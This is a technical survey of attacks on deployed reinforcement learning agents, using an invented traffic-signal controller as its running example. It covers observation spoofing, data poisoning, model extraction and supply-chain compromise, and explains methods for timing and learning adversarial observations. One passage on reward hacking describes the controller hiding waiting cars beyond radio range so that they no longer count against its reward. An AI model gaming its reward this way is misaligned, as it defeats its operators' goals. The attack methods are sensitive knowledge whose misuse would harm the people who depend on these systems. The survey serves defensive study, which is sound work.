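# Attacks on deployed reinforcement learning systems: observation spoofing, data poisoning, model extraction and supply-chain compromise

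## Learning agents in service, and how a threat to them is described

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent reads a description of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things went. Over many rounds, its choices shift towards the actions that bring more reward. Companies use such agents to place advertising bids, match drivers to passengers, reorder stock and run cooling systems. Some people would gain if those agents chose differently. They can send an agent false observations, corrupt its training data, copy its behaviour, or tamper with a component that its operator got from someone else. What an attacker can achieve depends a good deal on whether the agent keeps learning after it is deployed.

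A traffic-signal controller at a single junction is one example of a deployed learning agent. Approaching vehicles report their positions by radio, and every ten seconds the controller either holds the current green or switches to the next phase. Its reward is the negative of the total waiting time. Each night the operator retrains it on the day's log. Anyone on the pavement can watch the lights, and another company supplied the simulator in which the controller was first trained.

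The junction is invented, but researchers have built similar controllers in simulation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports average delays 11 to 32 per cent lower than under a well-tuned conventional controller, and lists the remaining obstacles to using the method on real streets. The controller in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) relies on fixed roadside sensors, and the paper leaves the use of data from vehicles to future work.

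### The decision process

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function and a discount factor. At the junction, the state is the true position and speed of every vehicle and the present phase of the lights. The actions are to hold or to switch. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

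A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. It often gives probabilities rather than a single answer. The agent learns a policy that earns a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that switching the lights now leads to rewards of −30, −20 and −10 over the next three steps. The return over those steps is −30 − 18 − 8.1, or −56.1. Holding the green might give rewards of −20, −30 and −40, for a return of −79.4. Switching therefore has the higher return over the full thirty seconds, although holding gives a higher reward in the first ten.

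The discount factor determines how far into the future consequences count in an agent's training, and operators choose very different values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives 0.9998 per minute for an advertising bidder at Meta, so a reward three and a half days away still counts for more than a third of its face value. A system for promoting new items on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao used 0.5 per day, so a sale tomorrow counted half as much as a sale today.

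The action value is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

Many algorithms estimate action values from experience and derive the policy from them. According to Rawat, Facebook's push notification system estimates one action value for sending a message and another for dropping it, then uses the difference to set the probability of sending.

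These formulas use the state, but a deployed agent rarely has access to it. The agent instead receives observations about the state. In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) point out that the observation and the state can differ because sensors can be imprecise. They also treat the reward as something the agent perceives through its sensors. The junction controller, for example, receives only messages about the cars. McFadden and colleagues formalise this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an observation function relates the state to what the agent observes.

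### One decision through a deployed system

Suppose nine cars are waiting at the red light on the side road. Their radios, which are the system's sensors, broadcast their positions. A receiver in the roadside cabinet collects the messages, and software turns them into an observation that gives the number of vehicles on each approach and how long they have waited. The policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to switching the lights and 0.1 to holding them, and a random draw selects switching. The signal hardware, which is the actuator, then changes the lights. Ten seconds later, another program calculates the reward, which is the negative of everyone's total waiting time. It takes the waiting times from the same radio messages as the observation, so one false message can enter the record through both the observation and the reward.

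The record then goes into the log. According to Rawat, the clearest public account of what such a log contains comes from Horizon, the Facebook platform that runs the notification system. Each record holds the state, the action, the actions that were available, the next state and the time until the next decision. It also holds the propensity, the probability with which the policy in service chose the logged action (0.9 in the example). Horizon stores a list of business measurements instead of a reward, and computes the reward at training time as a weighted sum of them. Whoever sets the weights can therefore change the reward of every old record without altering the log.

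At night a training program reads the log and produces a new candidate policy. The candidate must pass an approval test before deployment, which usually begins with off-policy evaluation, a way to estimate how well a policy would perform using data logged under other policies. Horizon runs six such estimators automatically, and their results are used to choose which candidates get a live trial. A candidate that passes serves a fraction of users and still takes some random actions to explore. A traffic junction can't divide its users between policies, so its operator would have to alternate the old and new policies over time. The ride-hailing company DiDi did this with its dispatching agent, switching every three hours.

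If the trial goes well, the new policy takes over in the morning, and operators use that day's log to train the next one. They accept the trouble of this loop because it improves performance. In Horizon's live comparisons, a new policy at first performed about as well as the system it replaced, then improved as its training data shifted from its predecessor's decisions to its own.

### How often the policy changes

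Some agents do not run in such a loop. In the simplest arrangement, called a frozen policy, the operator trains the agent, installs it, and changes nothing afterwards. The junction controller would be a frozen policy if the city had bought it from the simulator company and left it alone. Rawat also places the first ChatGPT in this category, because its reinforcement learning ended before release.

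Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, with no new interaction, and the policy usually stays frozen in service. Meta trains its advertising bidder offline because a poorly trained bidding policy could lose millions of dollars within hours on live auctions. To collect data, Meta added small random variations to its existing controller's bids for two weeks, which reduced performance by about half a per cent and produced a dataset covering some 200,000 campaigns. It then ran a learning algorithm on that dataset and copied only a couple of dozen tuned numbers into the existing controller.

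In periodic retraining, the agent acts under a fixed policy for a while, the operator trains a new policy on the agent's own logs, and the cycle repeats. The junction's operator does this each night. Rawat describes the same arrangement in live trials on the cooling plant of two commercial buildings, where the operators retrained the agent daily on all the data collected so far. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a version in which each live trial both measures the current policy and collects the records for training the next, so an attacker who disturbs a trial affects both the measurement and the training data.

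In the most extreme case, an agent updates after every step, so its policy never stays fixed for more than one step. Large systems tend to update often, but not after every step. For example, DiDi's dispatcher matches drivers to orders every two seconds and updates its table of location values every ten seconds.

The term "learning from operational logs" covers periodic retraining and updating after every step. In both cases, the agent's decisions help determine the data it later learns from. The term does not cover a frozen policy or a single offline training run, even if the dataset came from an earlier agent's logs. The update schedule matters for security because nightly retraining leaves some hours to inspect the log and test the new policy, whereas an update every few seconds leaves almost none.

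### Documented deployments

Rawat finds that field applications of reinforcement learning outside games, robotics and language models are rare, and that few are adequately documented. Two recent papers by operators give enough detail to show how an agent learns. Both come from the Alibaba group, so the evidence is narrow, and both report the company's own measurements.

*MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a system used in Taobao's shopping recommender. Such recommenders narrow millions of items to a short list in several stages, and engineers normally use the same settings for every user. MARS uses a small language model to choose the settings for each user. It has run for three months and serves more than ten million people a day. In two-week trials, the largest gain in transaction value was 7.3 per cent.

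MARS does learn in service, as Taobao retrains the policy once a week on about 100,000 examples drawn from logged requests, with clicks, purchases and amounts paid as the feedback. Two features limit what enters and leaves this training loop. First, experimental settings never reach users. A replay system runs them on stored requests, and a separate model, which does not change during this stage, estimates how users would have responded. Second, before any new setting takes effect, two sets of checks compare it with the permitted format, models and ranges. The old configuration serves as a fallback, and a master switch can turn MARS off. These checks stop a malformed setting but would pass a well-formed one that the policy had learned from fake clicks.

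The second is an agent for reordering stock. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2025 the agent handled replenishment for every product Alibaba sells on Tmall, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Rawat adds that Alibaba retrains it roughly every six weeks on the latest ninety days of data, and that the full rollout cut the time goods spend in the warehouse by one to two days without increasing stockouts. The comparison was with a simulation of the old policy.

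Whether DeepStock learns from its own decisions is less clear-cut. It learns in service, with its policy changing every few weeks, but it trains by simulating orders against a record of past demand that comes mostly from customers. The agent's own orders affect that record only when they are too small and a product sells out. Nobody can then observe how many more people wanted the product, so Alibaba replaces the sales figure with an estimate based on when stock ran out. DeepStock falls under learning from operational logs only to that extent, while MARS falls under it fully.

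### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Without one, a claim that an attack "works" means little, because almost any system fails against an attacker with unlimited powers.

A description of a threat starts with the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the classification published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts goals by what the attacker violates. An attack on availability stops others from using the system, as when someone jams the junction for a morning. An attack on integrity makes the system serve the attacker's purpose, for instance by giving one haulage firm's lorries a green light. An attack on privacy, broadly defined, extracts confidential information, including the workings of the model itself. Demontis and colleagues describe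 goals in terms of the decision process: drive the return as low as possible, bring the environment to a chosen state, make the agent learn a chosen policy, or copy the agent. Their list suits reinforcement learning better, since an attacker may care about where a long series of decisions ends up rather than about any single decision.

Access is what the attacker can read, alter or query. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control over training data, the model, the inputs to a trained model and source code, as well as the ability to submit queries and see the answers. Their scheme assumes that training comes before deployment, but an agent that learns from its own logs keeps training after it is deployed. A driver who sends a false position at 8.15 has altered an input to a trained model, and by midnight the same message is training data. Access that would be modest against a frozen controller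 therefore lets an attacker do more against one that retrains.

An attacker's knowledge of a system differs from their access to it, although being able to read the system's files often provides that knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing and work through the interfaces open to ordinary users. In a grey-box attack, they have partial knowledge, such as the design without the learned parameters, or data resembling the training data. At the junction, an engineer with full access to the operator's files is a white-box attacker. The simulator company is a grey-box attacker, because it knows the environment in which the controller first learned but not the controller's present policy. A person on the pavement has black-box knowledge and less than query access, because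 they can see what the lights do but cannot choose the traffic. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and justify white-box attacks mainly as worst-case tests, so a successful white-box attack is weak evidence of what the person on the pavement could do.

Their classification has no separate heading for the attacker's budget, but for an agent in service the budget often determines whether an attack can succeed. It covers how many vehicles the attacker controls, how far a reported position can stray from the true one before someone notices, what share of the log they can alter, how many hours they can spend watching, and how long they can sustain the attack. The haulage firm might want green lights for its lorries, know nothing about the policy, control the radios of five vehicles, and be able to shift each reported position by a few metres. That fully describes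 an attack on a frozen controller, which stops working when the five vehicles leave. For the controller that retrains each night, the threat model must also include how many days the firm can keep the attack going.

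## The four kinds of attack and how to tell them apart

The haulage firm has several ways to get green lights for its lorries. It could send the controller false positions, or slip records into the log so that the controller learns to favour the road its lorries use. It could bribe someone at the simulator company to change the program in which the controller first trained. It could also work out the policy by watching the lights, and so learn when its lorries should arrive without changing anything at the junction. These attacks differ in what the attacker alters or learns, when it does so, and what access it needs.

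### Definitions

In observation spoofing, the attacker gives a trained agent false observations as it makes decisions, without changing the true state. This requires access to a sensor, the channel between the sensor and the agent, or something the sensor picks up. At the junction, the firm's five radios report that its lorries are waiting at the stop line when they are still some way up the road, and the controller switches the lights for them. The policy stays the same, so the direct effect ends when the false messages stop.

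The definition applies only if the observation is false. If the firm sends five more lorries down the side road, it has changed the state, and the controller observes that change correctly. Objects that fool a sensor are less clear-cut. Demontis and colleagues describe an attack, tested in a driving simulator, in which black lines painted on the road made a self-driving car turn the wrong way. It makes most sense to count this as spoofing because, although the paint changes the state in one sense, it doesn't change the course of the road, which is the part of the state that matters to the task.

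Data poisoning means altering, adding or removing training data so that the agent learns a policy the attacker prefers. The attacker acts before or during training, and the effect appears in later decisions. The attacker needs a way to change the data, either directly or by doing something that the operator will record. At the junction, the attacker targets the log at any point before the nightly training program reads it. A poisoned record can keep affecting the lights long after the attacker has left.

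Model extraction means building a copy of a policy from its visible behaviour or its answers to queries. The attacker changes nothing and works while the policy is in service. Someone on the pavement could record the traffic queues and the lights for a few weeks, then train a program to predict the lights from the queues. Breaking into the roadside cabinet and taking the policy file would also produce a copy, but that is ordinary theft and needs different access.

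Supply-chain compromise means attacking an agent through a component its operator obtains from someone else, such as a simulator, a trained policy, a dataset or software. The attacker tampers with the component before delivery or during an update, and needs access to the supplier or the delivery route but not to the operator. The junction's operator depends in this way on the simulator company and on whoever wrote the software that turns radio messages into observations.

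### How existing schemes divide the ground

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the stage of learning at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Their list of capabilities contains the five forms of control and access in the threat model above and one restriction, "label limit", which means that the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels, such as the captions on photographs. This restriction fits reinforcement learning badly because a logged decision has no label. The nearest equivalent is the reward. Their account of the stages of learning mentions reinforcement learning only in one clause, in a list of learning methods.

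Demontis and colleagues built their scheme for reinforcement learning. They separate attackers who can change training data from those who can reach only a trained agent, then sort attacks by whether they violate integrity, availability or privacy. They also classify attacks by what the attacker changes, such as the observation, environment, reward or action, and by how often the agent updates its policy, which affects how soon a change to the training data takes effect. They have no class for supply-chain compromise, though they mention that an attacker might alter the code that trains the agent. They consider this less likely than tampering with the sensors or the surroundings.

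Two other surveys sort attacks by the part of the decision process that the attacker disturbs. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) use four categories: state, action, environment and reward. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use state, action, reward and model, and count both false observations and changes to the environment as attacks on the state. Sorting attacks this way makes it easy to see which parts of an agent researchers have attacked, but leaves no obvious place for copying a policy, which doesn't disturb the decision process.

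General security catalogues cover reinforcement learning much less. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American non-profit research organisation, follows an intrusion from the attacker's preparations to the final damage. Its 2026.07 version has sixteen tactics, which are the attacker's goals, such as initial access, persistence or impact. Several apply well to the junction. Model access includes access to the physical surroundings where the system collects its data, which a driver with a radio would have. An attacker can gain initial access through a sensor. *ATLAS* lists poisoned training data under persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold in a system, which fairly describes its effect on a controller that retrains every night.

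None of the sixteen definitions mentions reinforcement learning. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) mentions it only as a defence, in an account of additions to the catalogue. Developers can use reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback to make a generative model follow safety policies.

Microsoft's guidance for its engineers, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), consists of questions for a security review and a list of eleven threats. One question concerns reinforcement learning and asks whether a team is using it on uncurated public content. The question is sensible for any agent that learns from the public's behaviour, but the guidance does not develop it. The threats come from a classification in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), which separates intentional failures,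 caused by an attacker, from unintentional ones. Reinforcement learning appears there mainly as a source of accidents.

Unlike the other schemes, the one by Siva Kumar and colleagues also classifies each attack by whether the attacker breaks the technical rules on who may use the system. They judge that false inputs, poisoned data and model stealing don't break these rules, because the attacker can send the same kinds of input as any other user. They judge that the rules are broken by attacks through a supplier, in which someone trusted misuses that trust.

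| Kind of attack | Vassilev and colleagues | Demontis and colleagues | Siva Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation spoofing | Evasion, through control of the inputs to a trained model | A change to observations after training | Perturbation; breaks no access rules |
| Data poisoning | Poisoning, through control of training data | A change to inputs during training | Poisoning; breaks no access rules |
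| Model extraction | A privacy attack, through queries | Model stealing, by monitoring the agent's actions | Model stealing; breaks no access rules |
| Supply-chain compromise | A separate heading, with model poisoning under it | No class | Several separate attacks; breaks access rules |

The access column implies that an operator who checks only for unauthorised logins would miss three of the four kinds of attack, at least when the attacker carries them out as Siva Kumar and colleagues assume. But data poisoning can also violate access rules, for example when an intruder breaks into the operator's database to edit the log.

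### One incident can belong to two kinds

A single incident can belong to two of these four kinds of attack, because supply-chain compromise is defined by how the attacker gets into the system and the other three by what the attacker does there or takes away.

In an example from Marshall and colleagues, a company trains its models on oil futures data from a well-known, trusted website, and an attacker breaks into the website and changes the figures. The company has suffered both a supply-chain compromise, because the attack came through a provider, and data poisoning, because its models learn from false data. The junction's operator is in the same position if the simulator company alters the arrival times of its simulated lorries. The categories also overlap in the index by Vassilev and colleagues. They list model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters, under availability,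 integrity and supply-chain attacks, with a different reference number each time.

Recording both labels is useful because they call for different work. For poisoning, the operator needs to find the bad records, set them aside and retrain. If the attack is also a supply-chain compromise, the operator needs to find out what else came from the same supplier and which other customers received it. An operator who cleaned the data without asking about the supplier might download the same false figures again the following week.

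A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a chosen signal is present. It also spans several of the four kinds of attack, so it does not need a fifth heading. An attacker can plant it through either poisoned data or a compromised component, and the signal then reaches the agent through its observations. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later inputs. Demontis and colleagues contrast them with targeted poisoning, where the agent learns to misbehave in a situation that will come up anyway, such as meeting a yellow car. In targeted poisoning, the attacker need not be present when the situation arises.

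Attacks can also follow one another. Marshall and colleagues point out that someone who has extracted a copy of a model can use it to develop inputs for a spoofing attack offline, where the operator sees no suspicious traffic. Unlike in the oil futures case, each step is a complete attack with its own access and its own chance of failure, so a threat model should describe them separately.

### Hard cases

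A false observation can end up in the training data. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, learned partly from its conversations with users, and hostile users corrupted its later output. Siva Kumar and colleagues class this as poisoning, although the users only sent messages to a deployed system. By the same reasoning, the false position sent at 8.15 starts as spoofing and becomes poisoning after the nightly retraining. It remains only spoofing if the operator deletes the record before then or never retrains.

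The attacker may not have intended the second effect. The haulage firm might want one green light and not know that the controller retrains. Strictly, poisoning requires an attacker who wants to change what the agent learns, so a threat model should classify attacks by aim. After an incident, however, the operator rarely knows the aim and has to repair the policy either way, so classifying by effect is more useful.

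Accurate records can poison an agent. Suppose the firm parks real lorries on the side road every evening, so that the log fills with records of long queues there. This fits the definition of poisoning, which covers adding data as well as altering it, because the firm has chosen what goes in. The firm's aim does matter here, because roadworks could produce exactly the same records without an attacker, and no test on the log alone could tell the two cases apart.

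Another participant can also mislead the agent through legal moves. Demontis and colleagues describe an attack in a two-player game where the attacker controls the opponent and plays so that the agent cannot win, a strategy known as an adversarial policy. This is not spoofing, because the agent sees the game as it really is. Demontis and colleagues classify it as a training-time attack, and it does count as poisoning if the agent learns from those games. Against a frozen policy, it would fit none of the four kinds. The firm could do something similar without sending any false radio messages, by spacing its real lorries in whatever pattern makes the controller respond worst.

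Reward hacking has no attacker. It happens when the reward that designers specify differs from what they want, and the agent finds an unintended way to earn it. The junction controller might learn to let the side-road queue grow until its tail is out of radio range, where waiting cars no longer count against it. Siva Kumar and colleagues class reward hacking as an unintentional failure, and it belongs there even if the damage looks like sabotage. If an intruder edits the reward so that the controller learns the same habit, the attack is data poisoning. The policy could be identical in both cases, so the operator would have to check who changed the reward and when.

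Sensor noise has no attacker either, but people sometimes treat resistance to noise as evidence of resistance to attack. The difference is easy to state mathematically. Let $J(\pi,\delta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under a disturbance $\delta$, and let $\Delta$ be the set of disturbances that could occur. Noise picks a disturbance at random, while a fully informed attacker picks the worst one:

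$$\text{noise: } \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[J(\pi,\delta)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \min_{\delta \in \Delta} J(\pi,\delta)$$

Suppose ten different errors in the radio messages are equally likely. Nine of them leave the junction's return at −50, and one, which hides the car at the head of a long queue, lowers it to −150. If the errors occur at random, the average return is −60, which the operator might reasonably accept. An attacker who knows which error does the damage can cause it every time, for a return of −150. Wu and colleagues describe robust training as a search for the policy with the highest worst-case return. They also report experiments on robot arms and simulated driving in which an attack steered the agents without knowledge of their policies, and did so more effectively than random disturbances.

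A single record can't distinguish a fault from an attack, because a faulty radio and an attacker may send the same wrong position. Only a pattern across many records, such as errors that keep benefiting the same lorries, might reveal an attack.

Copying a policy can be legitimate. In distillation, engineers train a small network to imitate a larger one, often because the small one is cheaper to run. The operator might do this to fit the controller into a smaller cabinet. Someone who extracts a policy covertly may use much the same method. Demontis and colleagues found one attack on the privacy of a reinforcement learning policy, and it relied on imitation learning. They define model stealing as copying a model without consent. Only consent reliably separates it from licensed distillation, because a person stealing a model may be a paying customer sending ordinary queries. Siva Kumar and colleagues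 cite researchers who recovered a credit-risk model from BigML, a commercial prediction service, with 1,150 such queries in ten minutes.

Consent may depend on a contract, which might allow a customer to query a policy but forbid them to train a competing one on the answers. The query log would look the same whether or not the contract allowed that training. Extraction is therefore best understood as a technique that becomes an attack when the owner has not agreed to it.

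### What the four kinds leave out

An attacker can tamper with the agent's actions or with the actuators that carry them out. Lei and colleagues give the example of an attacker making a self-driving car turn right when its best action is to go straight. At the junction, the policy would choose to switch the traffic lights, but an attacker with access to the control cabinet would keep them from changing.

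An attacker can delay rewards without changing their values, so that the agent credits the wrong action. Demontis and colleagues' tables of published attacks list many that change the reward but none that only delays it.

A denial-of-service attack stops the agent from deciding in time, either by jamming its sensors or by sending it inputs that take unusually long to process. Vassilev and colleagues note that slow-input attacks require only the ability to send queries, but in 2021 Demontis and colleagues knew of no test of them on reinforcement learning.

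Finally, an attacker can try to infer private training data from a policy's behavior, such as whether a certain car passes the junction every morning. Demontis and colleagues suggested that such attacks might carry over from other kinds of machine learning. Lei and colleagues cite a related result by Pan and colleagues, who inferred facts about an agent's surroundings from its transition probabilities.

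There is a good case for adding some of these to the list. Surveys that specialise in reinforcement learning treat the action as a separate target, and an agent that controls machinery can do harm through its actuators even when its observations are accurate. Privacy also matters more in some settings than at a road junction. Lei and colleagues mention agents that choose medical treatment from patients' health data, and those records could easily be worth more to a thief than the policy.

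One reason not to use a longer list is that several of these attacks have little to do with learning. Cutting the power to the lights would stop any controller, and Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the underlying platform to conventional security. Longer lists also tend to overlap more. Of the eleven attacks that Siva Kumar and colleagues list, four involve a dishonest provider, a tampered model or a flaw in someone else's software, and one bad download could expose an operator to several of them. Wu and colleagues find that most published attacks on reinforcement learning target the state, including observations, and fewer target actions or rewards. This suggests that the four kinds cover much of the research, but it doesn't show what attackers do outside the laboratory.

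If an agent learns from its own log, two of the omitted attacks, tampering with actuators and delaying rewards, mostly count as data poisoning. If someone holds the lights when the controller has chosen to switch them, the log records a switch followed by a queue that failed to clear, and the nightly training program learns that switching does not help. Delayed rewards have a similar effect, because the program pairs each decision with the outcome of an earlier one. Delaying rewards would not affect a frozen policy, which no longer uses them. Tampering with its actuators would still work, but as ordinary sabotage rather than data poisoning. Denial of service and attacks that infer private data fall outside the four kinds in either case, so an operator who uses this list as a checklist needs to add them separately.

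## Observation spoofing of a trained agent

When someone sends the junction controller a false queue length, the controller acts on the report, but the real cars respond to the lights. Any analysis of spoofing therefore has to track both the reported traffic and the real traffic. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provided a model for doing this, and much later work uses it.

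### The state-adversarial model

Zhang and colleagues add an adversary to the Markov decision process. It is a mapping $\nu$ from each true state $s$ to the state $\nu(s)$ that the agent observes instead. The set $B(s)$ contains the states that the adversary may report when the true state is $s$. This set needs limits, because the observations would be worthless if the adversary could report anything. Suppose eight cars are waiting on the north road and five on the east road, and an attacker can add up to four phantom cars to the east queue. $B(s)$ then contains five reports, from the true one, (8, 5), to (8, 9).

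The agent chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, while the reward and the next state still depend on $s$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the lowest expected return that a permitted adversary can force from state $s$ satisfies a recursion:

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid \hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\right]$$

Here $p$ is the transition probability and $R$ the reward. The square brackets hold the reward for one step plus the discounted worst-case value of the next state. The sums average this over the actions the policy might choose and the states that might follow. The minimum picks the false report with the lowest average. The false state $\hat s$ appears only inside the policy because it directly affects only the agent's choice of action. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, from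 any starting guess, converges on the worst-case values. For a small problem with known transition probabilities, an operator could calculate exactly how badly a frozen policy might do.

A partially observable Markov decision process can't describe this attacker in general, because it fixes the probability of each observation in advance, while the attacker chooses false observations based on the agent's policy.

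For the attacker, finding the best false reports is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the controller and the traffic together form the environment. The attacker observes the true state $s$ and, as its action, chooses a false report $\hat s$. The next state $s'$ follows with probability $\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the controller's. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so a best adversary exists under mild conditions, and the attacker can search for it with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) turned this into a practical attack in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The attacker does not need access to the policy's parameters, but must run the policy many times while learning, on the real system or on a copy.

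The defender has a harder problem. An ordinary Markov decision process has a deterministic policy that is best from every state, but Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that spoofing can remove this guarantee. In their three-state example, the adversary makes the agent mistake each state for another. The policy that is optimal without an attack then gets no reward, while a policy that acts at random still gets some because false observations don't change its actions. They also proved that sometimes no policy based only on the current observation, deterministic or random, is best from every state.

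At the junction, for example, suppose the controller receives a report of six cars north and seven east. The real east queue could be anything from three to seven. A controller that uses only the current report has to treat all these cases alike, so a rule that works well when the real queue is seven may work badly when it is three.

A policy can fall short of being best everywhere and still have a guaranteed minimum. Zhang and colleagues (2020) bound the largest loss in any state by how much the policy's choices can change when the observation changes:

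$$\max_s\left[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\right]\ \le\ 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\ \max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\right)$$

$V$ is the value without an attack, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, runs from 0, when the policy gives every action the same probability after both observations, to 1, when the two sets of possible actions don't overlap. The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.9, it multiplies $D_{TV}$ by 182 times $R_{\max}$, although two returns can differ by at most 20 times $R_{\max}$, so it is informative only if $D_{TV}$ stays below about 0.11. It has been useful mainly for suggesting a training method that discourages abrupt changes of action.

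### Four phases at the junction

A simplified traffic-light controller shows how much damage false reports can do. It gives the green light to the road with the longer reported queue. The queues start at eight cars on the north road and five on the east road. In each phase, two more cars join each queue, and then the green light clears up to six cars from one road. The attacker adds four phantom cars to every report of the east queue.

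| Phase | Green, no attack | Queues at end (north, east) | Report under attack | Green under attack | True queues at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 4, 7 | 8, 9 | East | 10, 1 |
| 2 | East | 6, 3 | 10, 5 | North | 6, 3 |
| 3 | North | 2, 5 | 6, 7 | East | 8, 0 |
| 4 | East | 4, 1 | 8, 4 | North | 4, 2 |

In phases 1 and 3, the controller would have chosen north if it had seen the true queues, so the attack flipped two of its four decisions. The queue totals, summed over the phases, rose only from 32 to 34. A green light lets six cars through on either road, as long as at least six are there to use it. In phase 1 the east road had seven, so the flip didn't change the total number of cars waiting. In phase 3 it had five, so one place went unused and one extra car was left waiting at the end of phases 3 and 4.

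An attacker who did nothing until phase 3 would have caused the same loss with one flip. The loss also depends on when cars arrive. If the new cars arrived after each green instead of before it, the attack would flip the same two phases but raise the total from 33 to 40. The share of flipped actions is therefore a poor measure of the lost return.

Neither measure captures what the haulage firm wants. The attack reduces the sum of the east road's queues from 16 to 6 and raises the north road's from 16 to 28. If the firm's lorries use the east road, the attack has succeeded, but an operator who monitors only the total might not notice.

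Published experiments also show that an attack can change more of an agent's actions yet reduce its return less. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked a defended agent playing Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. Rotating the image by one degree changed 26.9 per cent of the agent's actions and left it with a score of 27.2. One of their own attacks changed only 22.8 per cent of actions but cut the score to 21.8. Two older attacks both left a score of 29.0, although one changed about three times as many actions as the other.

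### Choosing when to attack

Early research, from 2017, used video games. Huang and colleagues altered every frame that an agent saw. For each frame, they calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's output, then shifted the pixels slightly in the harmful direction. They altered each frame without taking account of the frames before or after it.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked only when the agent had a strong preference between its actions. For a policy that gives probabilities, they measured the preference as

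$$c(s)=\max_a\pi(a\mid s)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s)$$

and altered the frame whenever $c(s)$ passed a threshold. In the table-tennis game Pong, a wrong move matters little while the ball is far away, but loses the point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. Across five Atari games, this timed attack took away as much reward as attacking every frame, with about a quarter as many false frames.

How strongly an agent prefers an action is only a rough guide to how much harm a mistake will do later. At the junction, the north queue is three cars longer than the other at the start of phase 1 and, under attack, also at the start of phase 3. An attacker who judged the controller's preference by that difference couldn't tell the harmless flip from the harmful one.

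The attacker in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) plans further ahead. It first learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then simulates the possible wrong actions over the next few steps and attacks only if one of them leads to a bad enough outcome. One false observation was enough in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, where the attacker judged outcomes by the car's distance from the centre of the road. Two were enough in Pong and Breakout. These counts depend on the attacker forecasting accurately and being able to induce the chosen wrong action at the right moment.

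Lin and colleagues also tried to steer an agent to a particular state. Their attacker planned a sequence of actions that would lead there, then altered each frame so that the agent would take the next action in the plan. This worked more than 70 per cent of the time. This targeted attack is closer to what the haulage firm would want than one that only lowers the return.

Attacking at every step can keep the agent from the worst outcome. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a grid world in which the best and worst routes pass through the same square and both go right from there. An attacker who always pushes the agent away from its preferred action makes it less likely to move right, and so less likely to reach the worst square. Their method first learns a policy that gets as little reward as possible,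 then alters the observations so that the victim imitates that policy.

The learned attack of Zhang and colleagues (2021) also accounts for long-term effects, because it trains the adversary on the total reward. They tested it on simulated robots that earn reward by moving forward. A four-legged robot called Ant scored 5,687 without an attack and 5,261 with random noise in its observations. The strongest earlier attack reduced the score to 268, and the learned adversary reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards. All the attacks kept their changes to the observations within the same size limit, so the difference came from how well they chose the false observations.

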